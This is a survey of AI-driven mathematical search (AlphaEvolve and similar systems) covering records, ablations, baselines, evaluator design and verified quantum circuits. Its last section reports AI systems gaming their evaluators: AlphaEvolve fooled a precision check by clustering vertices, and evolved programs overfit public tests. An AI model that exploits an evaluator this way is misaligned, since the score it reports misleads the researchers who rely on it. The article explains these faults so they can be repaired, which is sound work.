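| System | Date | Upper bound on *C* | Lower bound on the second constant |
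|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | 1.5053 | 0.8962 |
| AlphaEvolve | November 2025 | 1.5032 | 0.9610 |
| TTT-Discover | January 2026 | 1.50286 | 0.9591 |
| ImprovEvolve | February 2026 | Not reported | 0.9626 |
| EinsteinArena | June 2026 | Not reported | 0.9626 |
| Written memory | October 2026 | 1.502745 | 0.9608 |

Public leaderboards may already list a lower bound on *C* than 1.502745.

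### The other side of the bound

The best proved lower bound on *C* is about 1.28. Together, the searches since May 2025 have closed about 3% of the gap between the two bounds. Better step functions can't raise the lower bound.

Researchers have also started to use AI to find lower bounds. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) uses agents to look for simplified versions of the problem whose solutions give valid lower bounds. *Grokability in five inequalities* (2026) reports an improved lower bound for a related autocorrelation inequality, found through conversations with the chatbot Grok.

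Evolutionary search can struggle when the candidate is a proof. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a system that improves constants by revising formal proofs. For comparison, the researchers ran an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve on one of their problems, the Korenblum constant from complex analysis. Of the 103 programs it tested, 88 proved the same bound as the starting program and 15 failed. The language model made only cosmetic edits and never tried to change the proof's structure. This was a single run, with a different model and budget from the main experiments.

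### A record of 0.9637 and a true value of 1

The second constant measures how close an autoconvolution can come to being flat. The score of an autoconvolution *g* = *f* ∗ *f* is the area under *g*² divided by the product of *g*'s area and its peak value. It can't be more than 1, because *g*² is never larger than *g* times the peak. A triangle, which is the autoconvolution of a single step, scores 2/3. A flat *g* would score 1, but Matolcsi and Vinuesa tentatively conjectured that no function could get arbitrarily close to 1.

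AlphaEvolve's record of 0.961 used 50,000 steps. Over the following year, other systems raised it by less than 0.003, and by 14 November 2026 the best score on EinsteinArena was 0.96366. As the scores leveled off, one might reasonably have guessed that the limit was around 0.97.

That month, Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić (2026), in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality*, proved that the constant is exactly 1. The score can never exceed 1, so they only needed functions with scores arbitrarily close to 1. They built functions whose autoconvolution has a huge number of separate flat stretches, all at nearly the same height, with almost all the area under them. To make each stretch flat, they used products of the numbers 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on. The heights 8, 4 and 3 in the earlier example are the first three of these numbers multiplied by 8.

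OpenAI's ChatGPT models found the proof in a series of largely autonomous chats between June and November 2026, with access to the mathematicians' notes on a related construction. The mathematicians simplified the proof, and one of the models produced a formal proof in Lean.

The search systems had little chance of finding such a function. Crmarić and colleagues give an example with a guaranteed score above 0.99, but it has more than 10 to the power 10²⁶ steps, so no computer could store it as a list of heights.

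## How much of the credit belongs to the search, and how much to the people and the scoring?

AlphaEvolve's records depend on the evolutionary search, the language model that writes the programs, the experts who set up the problem, and an evaluator fast enough to run millions of times. Any optimiser could use such an evaluator, so a record doesn't prove that evolving programs was necessary. To separate the contributions, researchers have removed parts of the system, changed what people tell it, and tried simpler methods on the same problems. On several problems, the formulation mattered more than the search method.

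### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues tested reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on two tasks. One was the search for matrix multiplication schemes. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The reduced versions differed from the full system as follows:

- **No evolution:** the language model received the same starting program every time.
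- **No context:** the prompt left out the background information.
- **No prompt evolution:** AlphaEvolve didn't develop its own instructions.
- **No full-file evolution:** on the matrix task, it could change only the function that measures a scheme's error.
- **Small model only:** it used one small language model instead of a mixture.

The full system did best on both tasks, and each part made a significant difference. But AlphaEvolve had set records on both tasks, so the parts may matter less elsewhere.

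Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with between 2 and 20 parallel threads to try to beat a 2010 bound of 1.5098 on the autocorrelation constant *C*. With more threads, it beat the bound sooner but made more calls to the language model in total.

They also compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still far cheaper overall. The cheapest way to beat the 2010 bound was to run the cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars in model fees. That figure leaves out the evaluator's computing time and the researchers' work.

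The cheap model couldn't find the best constructions for a harder problem about Nikodym sets, described below. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

### Sampling programs without evolution

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two methods that never use scores to decide which programs to build on. Random sampling draws many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and generates another batch.

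AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. The table shows five of the nine.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation constant *C* | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
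| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may account for some of the differences.

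The simple methods still did not match AlphaEvolve on every problem. None of the three $20 methods beat the 2010 bound on *C*, and all fell far short on the kissing number, one of the tasks where Novikov and colleagues found that evolution helped. But evolution alone can't explain AlphaEvolve's 593, because ShinkaEvolve also evolves its programs and reached only 402. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

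### Telling AlphaEvolve what is possible

A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. A plane whose coordinates come from a number system with *q* elements has *q*² points. When *q* is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out about *q*^(3/2) of them.

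Georgiev and colleagues first gave AlphaEvolve this problem without any hints, and it found sets that left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. They then reran the experiment, telling it that a set of about *q*² − *q*^(3/2) points was possible but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually several that matched the known size. For *q* = 101² = 10,201, *q*^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and *q* log *q* is about 94,000, so the difference is large even allowing for constant factors.

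The hint that made the difference came from earlier mathematicians. On an open problem, nobody knows the best possible size, although a researcher could offer a guess. The hint may also have led the language model to recall a published construction.

Advice about the method helped on another problem, where the goal is a long sequence of +1s and −1s. If you add up every *d*th term, the running total must stay between −2 and 2, whatever *d* is. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before its progress slowed. The researchers then suggested making the sequence multiplicative, so that term 6, for example, is the product of terms 2 and 3, and AlphaEvolve reached 380 terms in the same amount of time.

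They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. This is an impression from their own work rather than a controlled comparison like the Nikodym experiment, which changed only the prompt.

Gideoni and colleagues found a similar effect with ShinkaEvolve on the 26-circle problem. Its standard prompt gives the best known result, suggests putting larger circles in the middle and recommends a standard optimisation package. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

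Changing how the problem was formulated had a larger effect. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimise. With the same budget, all three $20 methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the first. The researchers made this change themselves, and the choice of search method then made little difference.

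### How mathematicians set up their experiments

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems they chose themselves. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, and published several papers based on the results.

A mathematician described the problem in ordinary language, and an AI assistant drafted the starting program and evaluator. Users rarely got the setup right the first time, so they typically ran short experiments and changed it before starting runs that lasted several days.

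Much of this work went into designing the score. One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. Scoring by the number of slices did not show whether a candidate was close to needing one fewer. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing candidates that missed some edges, with a high penalty for each miss, so that the search could improve gradually.

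The assistant also passed on what earlier users had learned, so new users didn't have to supply that expertise themselves. For example, experienced users had found that search mode worked better for kissing numbers than asking for the arrangement of spheres directly.

Some participants could attempt a problem only with this help. One said that without it, "I would have never really gotten anywhere". The researchers had built the interface themselves and had no comparison group using other tools, so we can't tell from the study how much AlphaEvolve added to what these mathematicians would have found anyway.

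In *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026), the mathematicians say they used AlphaEvolve for computational searches and numerical experiments. They describe the ideas, methods and proofs as their own.

### Using a standard solver

Some of AlphaEvolve's problems don't need a language model. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) gave three of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems to two unmodified general-purpose solvers, Xpress and SCIP.

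The user of a solver writes down the unknowns, the quantity to optimise and the conditions. For 32 circles in a square, the unknowns are the centres and radii, and the solver maximises the sum of the radii. Each circle must stay inside the square, and two circles with centres (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) and radii *r*₁ and *r*₂ don't overlap if

(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² ≥ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)².

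The solver can start from many random arrangements and improve each one. It then divides the range of possible values into regions and discards any region that provably can't contain a better answer.

The same group studied more shapes in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) and slightly improved its earlier result for 11 hexagons. A typical run had a time limit of about four hours. The table combines the best results from both papers.

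| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | Standard solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points in a plane, squared ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| 14 points in three dimensions, same ratio | Lower | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon, outer side length | Lower | 3.93010 | 3.92451 |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon, outer side length | Lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

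The largest of these improvements is about 0.14%. The solvers still relied on people to formulate the problems well. For example, hexagons can rotate, so the researchers needed a more advanced condition to ensure that no two overlap.

A solver can also bound how good any solution could be, though the bounds here are weak. The 32 circles fit inside a square of area 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so it can't exceed √(32/π), or about 3.19. The true maximum is between 2.9396 and 3.19. For packings of six or more polygons, the solvers generally couldn't improve on a similar limit based on area.

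Berthold and colleagues work for the organisations that develop the two solvers, and they picked problems that suit this approach. They acknowledge that the approach doesn't suit the kissing number problem, because the number of conditions grows too quickly. AlphaEvolve's results prompted them to try these problems.

Georgiev and colleagues give another example where a conventional method did better. The task is to write *N*! (the product of the numbers from 1 to *N*) as a product of *N* whole numbers, with the smallest as large as possible. For *N* = 4, the best answer is 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. AlphaEvolve improved on the existing benchmark for 20 values of *N*. Integer programming, a standard method for optimising over whole numbers, later gave the exact answer for every value tested. AlphaEvolve had found the exact answer for 10 of its 20 values.

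### What changes inside the programs

Evolved programs often call standard optimisers. Berthold and colleagues note that OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, wrote such a program for the 26-circle problem.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on mathematics and programming-contest problems. A language model sorted the edits into nine types. The most common type adjusted numerical settings. The edits most likely to raise the score were those that called an outside library, made the code more efficient or changed its structure. The model's labels agreed well with a human's overall, but not for outside libraries, so the finding about them is less certain.

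About 30% of the lines added during the searches were exact copies of lines the same run had deleted earlier. The best program in a typical mathematics run was only six edits from the starting program, and most of the other edits produced nothing useful. AlphaEvolve wasn't among the systems tested, and its program for the 48-multiplication scheme took 15 edits, so its searches may behave differently.

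Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs for the contest problems on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their gains on the public tests didn't carry over to the hidden ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite improving its public score.

### Sets too large to list

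Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, two people had improved its result on the sums-and-differences problem. The problem is to find large sets of whole numbers *A* and *B* with few distinct sums *a* + *b* but many distinct differences *a* − *b*. The exponent θ describes how much faster the number of differences can grow than the number of sums.

An earlier inequality turns a single set *U*, which contains 0 and no negative numbers, into a lower bound:

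θ ≥ 1 + log(*D*/*S*) / log(2*m* + 1).

Here *D* is the number of distinct differences between members of *U*, *S* is the number of distinct sums, and *m* is the largest member. For *U* = {0, 1, 3}, the sums are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the differences are the seven integers from −3 to 3. The bound is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079.

Before AlphaEvolve, the best bound from this inequality was 1.14465. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that gave 1.1479, then one of 54,265 that gave 1.1584. Later in May 2025, *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)* (Gerbicz, 2025) raised the bound to 1.173050, a slightly larger gain than AlphaEvolve's.

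Gerbicz's set has more than 10^43,546 members, so no computer could list them. He defined it mathematically and calculated the bound with software for arithmetic on very large numbers. In June, Zheng (2025) worked out in *Sums and differences of sets* what happens to the bound as sets of this kind grow without limit, and got 1.173077.

Both used methods closer to the original mathematical constructions than to AlphaEvolve's search. AlphaEvolve searched for an explicit list of numbers, so it could not produce sets of this size. A search could work with formulas for *D*, *S* and *m* instead, but someone would have to set it up that way.

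AlphaEvolve also did not find a known high-dimensional construction for a related problem. Without hints, it reached a bound of about 1.21 in a few hours, while that construction gives 1.2715.

On a third problem, where sets score higher for having more sums than differences, it did better, raising the bound from 1.0598 to 1.1219 without hints. *EvoDuet* reports a bound of 1.144999 from a set of 509 numbers. The system's program tried variations on a published family of sets, then refined the best ones by adding, removing and swapping members.

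### Human time, computing and failed attempts

Davis asked AlphaEvolve's developers to report how much human time and computing their results had taken, and which attempts had failed. Georgiev and colleagues met part of this request. They report failures as well as successes, and say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. They expect that a traditional approach started from scratch would typically take significantly longer, but this estimate covers only the setup.

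Their cost experiments give useful figures for the autocorrelation problem, but people outside DeepMind can't compare AlphaEvolve's costs with those of other systems. *EvoX* (2026) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven problems within 100 rounds, and notes that how many rounds AlphaEvolve used isn't public. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether AlphaEvolve's large lead on the kissing number came from a better search or from more computing.

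## Which problems can be scored by running code?

DeepMind's researchers say that AlphaEvolve suits "any problem whose solution can be described as an algorithm, and automatically verified", in a statement that appears in Halfacree, in *Google's DeepMind Announces AlphaEvolve, an LLM-Based AI Agent for the Hard Problems*. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the Oxford mathematician Simon Frieder calls such tasks a "narrow slice". In practice, a problem has to meet four conditions:

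- You can write each candidate down in a finite form.
- Checking a candidate takes far less time than finding a good one.
- The score improves gradually as candidates get closer to a solution.
- The score measures what you want, or something close to it.

A usable evaluator needs a finite description and a fast check. The score must also improve gradually to guide the search, and it must closely match the goal, or the search may find something nobody wants. Researchers can often rework a problem that fails one of these conditions.

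### Cutting an infinite problem down to a finite one

Many mathematical problems involve infinitely many objects, or objects that need infinitely many numbers to describe. For the autocorrelation constant, the searches covered only step functions, because a finite list of heights fully describes each one.

Georgiev and colleagues similarly restricted a problem about points and lines. The goal is to arrange *n* points and *m* lines to maximize the number of times a point lies on a line, so a point on three lines counts three times. A computer that rounds decimals can't distinguish a point on a line from one very close to it. The researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts are fractions, so the computer could check exactly whether each point lay on each line. AlphaEvolve readily found one of the main known constructions, a grid of points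 with lines chosen to pass through as many of them as possible.

Some arrangements of points and lines don't fit on a whole-number grid, so this search could miss the best one. But any arrangement it finds is also valid in the original problem, so its count is a lower bound there too. An upper bound proved only for the grid doesn't carry over, because an arrangement off the grid could exceed it. This is one reason the method is better suited to finding constructions than to proving statements about all objects.

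### Recasting a yes-or-no question

A search can sometimes disprove a statement about all objects by finding a single counterexample. The Erdős–Gyárfás problem is whether every graph in which each vertex has at least three edges contains a cycle (a closed route that repeats no vertex) whose length is a power of 2, such as 4, 8 or 16. The problem has no obvious quantity for a search to maximize.

Georgiev and colleagues searched for a counterexample to the Erdős–Gyárfás conjecture, which holds that every finite graph whose vertices all have at least three edges contains a cycle whose length is a power of 2. Their score penalized graphs in which some vertex had fewer than three edges, and subtracted points for every cycle whose length was a power of 2. For example, a graph of four vertices with an edge between every pair has three edges at each vertex, but loses points for its three cycles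 of length 4. A graph with no penalties would refute the conjecture.

AlphaEvolve tried graphs with up to 40 vertices and found no counterexample. The problem remains open because a counterexample could be larger or the search could have missed a small one.

### Touching cylinders

Can seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 each touch all the others? Four numbers describe the position and direction of each cylinder, and two cylinders touch exactly when their axes are a distance of 2 apart.

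The number of touching pairs is the obvious score, but it gives a search little guidance. It is 21 when all seven cylinders touch each other and 0 for almost every arrangement, because even a tiny gap counts as not touching. If two axes move from 2.1 apart to 2.05, the cylinders are closer to touching but the score stays the same.

Georgiev and colleagues instead added up (2 − distance)² over the pairs and asked AlphaEvolve to minimize the total. The same move now lowers that pair's contribution from 0.01 to 0.0025. A total of 0 would mean that every pair touches. They report that this continuous score made the search faster and more successful.

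For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the total to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Mathematicians had already proved that seven is possible, using calculations that took about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another. Comparing these times overstates AlphaEvolve's advantage, because its total is not exactly 0 and proving that an exact solution lies nearby would take further work.

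For eight cylinders, the total never fell below 0.003. This may be because there are more distances to get right than numbers to adjust. Moving or turning the whole arrangement doesn't change the distances, so six of the numbers that describe it can be ignored. That leaves 26 adjustable numbers and 28 distances for eight cylinders, compared with 22 numbers and 21 distances for seven. A solution for eight is therefore unlikely but not ruled out, and the question is still open.

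A gradual score can also improve when no solution exists. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points with no three on a line and no *k* forming a convex polygon. The score was based on the number of such polygons, and AlphaEvolve reduced that number to one for every *k* up to 8. Mathematicians have proved that the number can't reach zero for *k* = 4, 5 and 6, so a near miss is weak evidence that a solution exists.

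### When the quantity you want is slow to compute

Researchers sometimes score a proxy because the quantity they care about takes too much computing. Georgiev and colleagues looked for spherical harmonics, a type of wave pattern on a sphere, that were as even as possible, with no high peaks. Finding the highest peak takes a lot of computing. They therefore scaled all patterns to the same overall strength and started with the average of each pattern's fourth power, which they could calculate exactly. This average is a proxy because a pattern with a low average can still have a tall, narrow peak.

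### Finite objects that prove general theorems

A finite object can help prove a statement about problems of every size if an existing theorem connects the two. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to find such objects in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025). Their blog post, *AI as a research partner* (2025), calls the step from the finite object to the general statement "lifting".

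MAX-3-CUT and MAX-4-CUT are hard to solve even approximately. In MAX-3-CUT, you divide the vertices of a graph into three groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups. These edges are said to be cut. MAX-4-CUT uses four groups.

A standard way to prove that a problem is hard is to translate another hard problem into it, one small piece at a time. The recipe for translating each piece is called a gadget. Nagda and colleagues illustrate the idea with an older gadget, which runs as follows with a sign corrected in three of its conditions. The original condition is that at least one of the statements *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ is true. The gadget adds a new statement *z* and replaces the original condition with ten simpler ones:

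- *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *z* are each true (four conditions).
- No two of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both true (three conditions, one for each pair).
- If *z* is true, so is *x*₁, and likewise for *x*₂ and *x*₃ (three conditions).

If at least one of the three original statements is true, you can choose *z* so that seven of the ten conditions hold. If all three are false, at most six can hold. Because of this gap, the difficulty of the original problem carries over to the new one. You can use the same gadget for every condition in a problem, so checking one small gadget is enough for problems of any size.

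For MAX-3-CUT, AlphaEvolve found gadgets that turn equations into small graphs. An existing theorem shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where you can satisfy nearly all the equations from systems where you can satisfy only about a third. NP-hard means that no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the resulting graphs, you can cut about 57/62 of the edges in the first case and at most about 55/62 in the second. An algorithm that always cut more than 55/57 (about 0.965) of the maximum number of edges could therefore tell the cases apart, so guaranteeing that ratio is also NP-hard.

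That result was better than earlier ones based on gadgets, but a different method had already proved the stronger factor of 16/17, or about 0.941. For MAX-4-CUT, AlphaEvolve's gadget set a record by lowering the factor from 0.9883 to 0.987. A third gadget was for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of places. It is now known to be NP-hard to guarantee a tour at most 111/110 times the shortest length, up from the previous factor of 117/116.

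### Making a slow check fast

The MAX-4-CUT gadget has 19 vertices. Checking it by brute force means trying every way of dividing them among four groups, about 275 billion (4¹⁹) possibilities. Larger gadgets tended to be better, so the slow check limited the results.

Nagda and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the checking program. They asked for a version that could handle the largest possible graphs in an average of one second, and tested it on graphs generated in 20 ways. The resulting program skips whole groups of possibilities that cannot beat the best found so far. For the 19-vertex gadget, it was about 10,000 times as fast as brute force.

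A program that gives wrong answers quickly could also score well here. The researchers compared each program's answers with known ones and had a separate language model judge the code. Neither check was enough alone, but the researchers inspected the programs and found that the two together were. Brute force was too slow to provide known answers for the largest test graphs, so they used answers from programs AlphaEvolve had evolved earlier.

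The theorems don't depend on the fast program, because the researchers checked the final gadgets by brute force. The fast program took about one second for a 19-vertex gadget, which implies that brute force would take roughly three hours. That is acceptable for a final check but far too slow for a search.

A later paper with the same main title, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026), describes another shortcut, this time for Ramsey numbers. The aim is to find a large graph that has no group of *r* vertices all joined to each other and no group of *s* vertices with no edges between them. AlphaEvolve's programs estimated the number of these forbidden groups instead of counting them all. Such estimates can guide the search, but proving a bound still requires an exact count.

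### Supplying part of the answer with the candidate

Nagda and colleagues avoided a slow check in their work on random graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges, *d*. They wanted to know how tight a limit an efficient algorithm can certify on the largest cut of a typical graph of this kind into two groups.

Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu had linked this question to Ramanujan graphs, which are fixed graphs that resemble random ones. A graph is Ramanujan if all its eigenvalues (numbers calculated from its table of edges) except the largest are between −2√(*d* − 1) and 2√(*d* − 1). Their conjecture implies that if a Ramanujan graph has a cut containing a certain fraction of its edges, no efficient algorithm can certify a limit below that fraction for random graphs.

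Finding a graph's largest cut can take exponential time, so the researchers had AlphaEvolve produce a cut along with the graph. The evaluator rejected any graph that wasn't Ramanujan and otherwise returned the fraction of edges in the supplied cut. Both steps are fast, and the cut doesn't have to be the largest, since any cut proves that the graph has one at least that good.

Earlier searches had used graphs with up to 12 vertices, while AlphaEvolve found useful ones with as many as 163. For graphs with four edges at every vertex, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the fraction from 0.875 to 0.911. The researchers separately proved that an efficient algorithm can certify a limit of 0.916, so the remaining gap is small. The lower bound holds only if the conjecture is true, regardless of the graph's score. For graphs with three edges at every vertex, AlphaEvolve only matched the known bound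 for cuts.

### A proof checker as the evaluator

Quantum circuits are even harder to check by running them. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Simulating *n* qubits on an ordinary computer can require tracking 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10³⁰ for 100 qubits. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, explain that automated tools therefore usually use only rewrite rules known to preserve what a circuit does.

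One solution is to search only for circuits that an ordinary computer can check. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) do this for the most resource-intensive parts of larger quantum algorithms in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*.

*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction by using the proof checker Lean. For each task, researchers at Google specified what the circuit must do, how accurate it must be and how to count its cost. Teams of AI agents running on Gemini 4 then supplied a circuit, its cost, and proofs that both are correct.

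Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so it gives no indication that a candidate is nearly right. It determines which circuits count, and a separate score measures gradual improvement among them. That score is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive on error-corrected quantum computers, so lower is better.

A proof can cover every input the specification allows, which testing cannot do for circuits of this size. Lean can also check proofs of statements about all objects, as it did for OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4, but a person or a program has to find the proof first.

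| Task | Application | Previous cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing arcsine for 25-bit inputs | Loading numbers into a quantum state | More than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | More than 290 times |
| Simulating how hydrogen fuel slows an alpha particle | Fusion | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Simulating electrons and nuclei in a molecule excited by light | Photochemistry | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
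| Estimating energy levels in the enzyme cytochrome P450 | Drug metabolism | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

Most of the improvement for arcsine came before the agents used Lean. They began with circuits that an ordinary computer can verify in seconds, and reduced resource use to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times below the earlier figure. Lean then let them use other kinds of gate, which reduced it by another 11%. The other three circuits depended on Lean throughout.

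The specification also limited what the agents could find. The fusion circuit has to be correct only for states that electrons can physically occupy, and its main saving relies on there being at most two electrons at any point. The photochemistry circuit also has to work for physically impossible states, to match the earlier design it was compared with, so the agents couldn't use such shortcuts.

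### What the circuit cost leaves out

The score ignores most other gates, the choice of error-correcting code, the movement of data between qubits, and the qubits' physical layout. It also gives qubits and T gates equal weight, although qubits will probably be scarcer on early machines. On hardware that can run many T gates at once, the number of successive rounds of T gates matters more than the total number of T gates.

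The fusion, chemistry and enzyme circuits all use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than the designs they replace. They would therefore still score better if you weighted qubits and T gates differently, but the factors in the table would change.

None of the three is close to running on a real machine. The fusion circuit needs about 106 billion T gates per run, and the full calculation takes 500 runs. The first error-corrected machines are expected to perform roughly a million operations.

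### Problem types compared

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) focuses on which claims each kind of evidence supports. A program that passes its tests, or a proof that a proof checker accepts, meets the stated conditions, but any broader scientific claim needs further evidence. The table applies this idea to common types of problem.

| Problem type | Kind of evaluator | Cost per check | What a high score establishes |
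|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal combinatorics | Exact check | Almost nothing for small objects, but can grow exponentially with size | A bound on one side |
| Packing | Exact check, once rounding errors are ruled out | Very low: 32 circles have 496 pairs to compare | A bound on one side |
| Code speed | Correctness tests and a measurement | Many timing runs | The code is faster on the hardware and inputs tested |
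| Quantum circuits | Proof checker and a cost count | High when each circuit needs a new proof | The circuit is correct and has the stated cost |
| Chip layout | Simulation, or a proxy such as wire length | Low for a proxy, high for a full simulation | The design is better if the simulation or proxy is accurate |
| Scheduling | Simulation using past workloads | One replay of the records | The rule would have worked better on those workloads, if the simulation is accurate |
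| Materials | Simulation of a crystal's energy | High for a quantum-mechanical calculation, low for a learned approximation | The crystal is predicted to be stable |
| Model training | Statistical estimate on held-out data | One training run, from minutes to weeks | The model does better on similar data |

In a Nature article reprinted by Scientific American, Mario Krenn, who leads an AI and science research group at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, said that the approach could work wherever concrete metrics or simulations exist, such as in the design of microscopes and telescopes. It doesn't work for problems that need hands-on experiments. Each experiment is slow, and people usually have to prepare it and interpret the result, so a search can't test thousands of candidates. Robotic laboratories automate some of these steps, but Li points out that engineering the experiments,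 interpreting them and checking that they can be reproduced is still expensive.

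## How do searches exploit faults in an evaluator, and how are the faults repaired?

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks only the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (*x* − 0.5)(*x* − 0.6) is zero at 0.5 and 0.6 and positive at the other nine points, so it passes every test. But at 0.55 its value is 0.05 × (−0.05) = −0.0025.

A weak search may never find an invalid function that passes the tests, but a strong one will if the fault raises the score. Suppose the goal is to find the quadratic that equals 1 at *x* = 0, never goes negative between 0 and 1, and has the smallest area under its curve over that interval. The best valid answer is (1 − 1.5*x*)², with an area of 0.25. The function (1 − *x*/0.6)(1 − *x*/0.7) has an area of about 0.246 and passes all eleven tests, at *x* = 0, 0.1, ..., 1, although it is negative between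 0.6 and 0.7. No quadratic that passes the tests has a smaller area. A search that stops at 0.26 may well have found a valid function, but any result below 0.25 must be invalid.

Testing more points reduces the fault but doesn't remove it. With 101 points, the smallest area that passes is about 0.24996, and the function with that area is still invalid.

A worst-case bound stops functions from passing the tests while going negative between them. The slope of (*x* − 0.5)(*x* − 0.6) is never steeper than 1.1 between 0 and 1, and no point is more than 0.05 from a test point. A function with that limit on its slope can therefore fall at most 0.055 below its value at the nearest test point. If the evaluator requires a value of at least 0.055 at every test point, no such function can pass and still go negative. The drawback is that the evaluator also rejects (*x* − 0.5)², which is valid but touches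 zero.

### AlphaEvolve's exploits

Some of the "cheating phenomenon" that Georgiev and colleagues saw in AlphaEvolve came from faults of this kind. Their co-author Terence Tao (2025) wrote in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in their code. One task was to find a polygon where each vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place, where the evaluator couldn't tell the distances apart.

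Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or worst-case bounds where a measurement is uncertain. The researchers used such a bound for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the shape's path as a list of positions. A shape can fit at every listed position but cut through a wall between two of them, so the evaluator counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move.

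In a three-dimensional version with two turns, Georgiev and colleagues proved that AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, and estimated the true volume at 1.84. They estimated the two earlier candidates at 1.74 and 1.77. Scoring cautiously did little harm here, since even the guaranteed volume was higher than both estimates.

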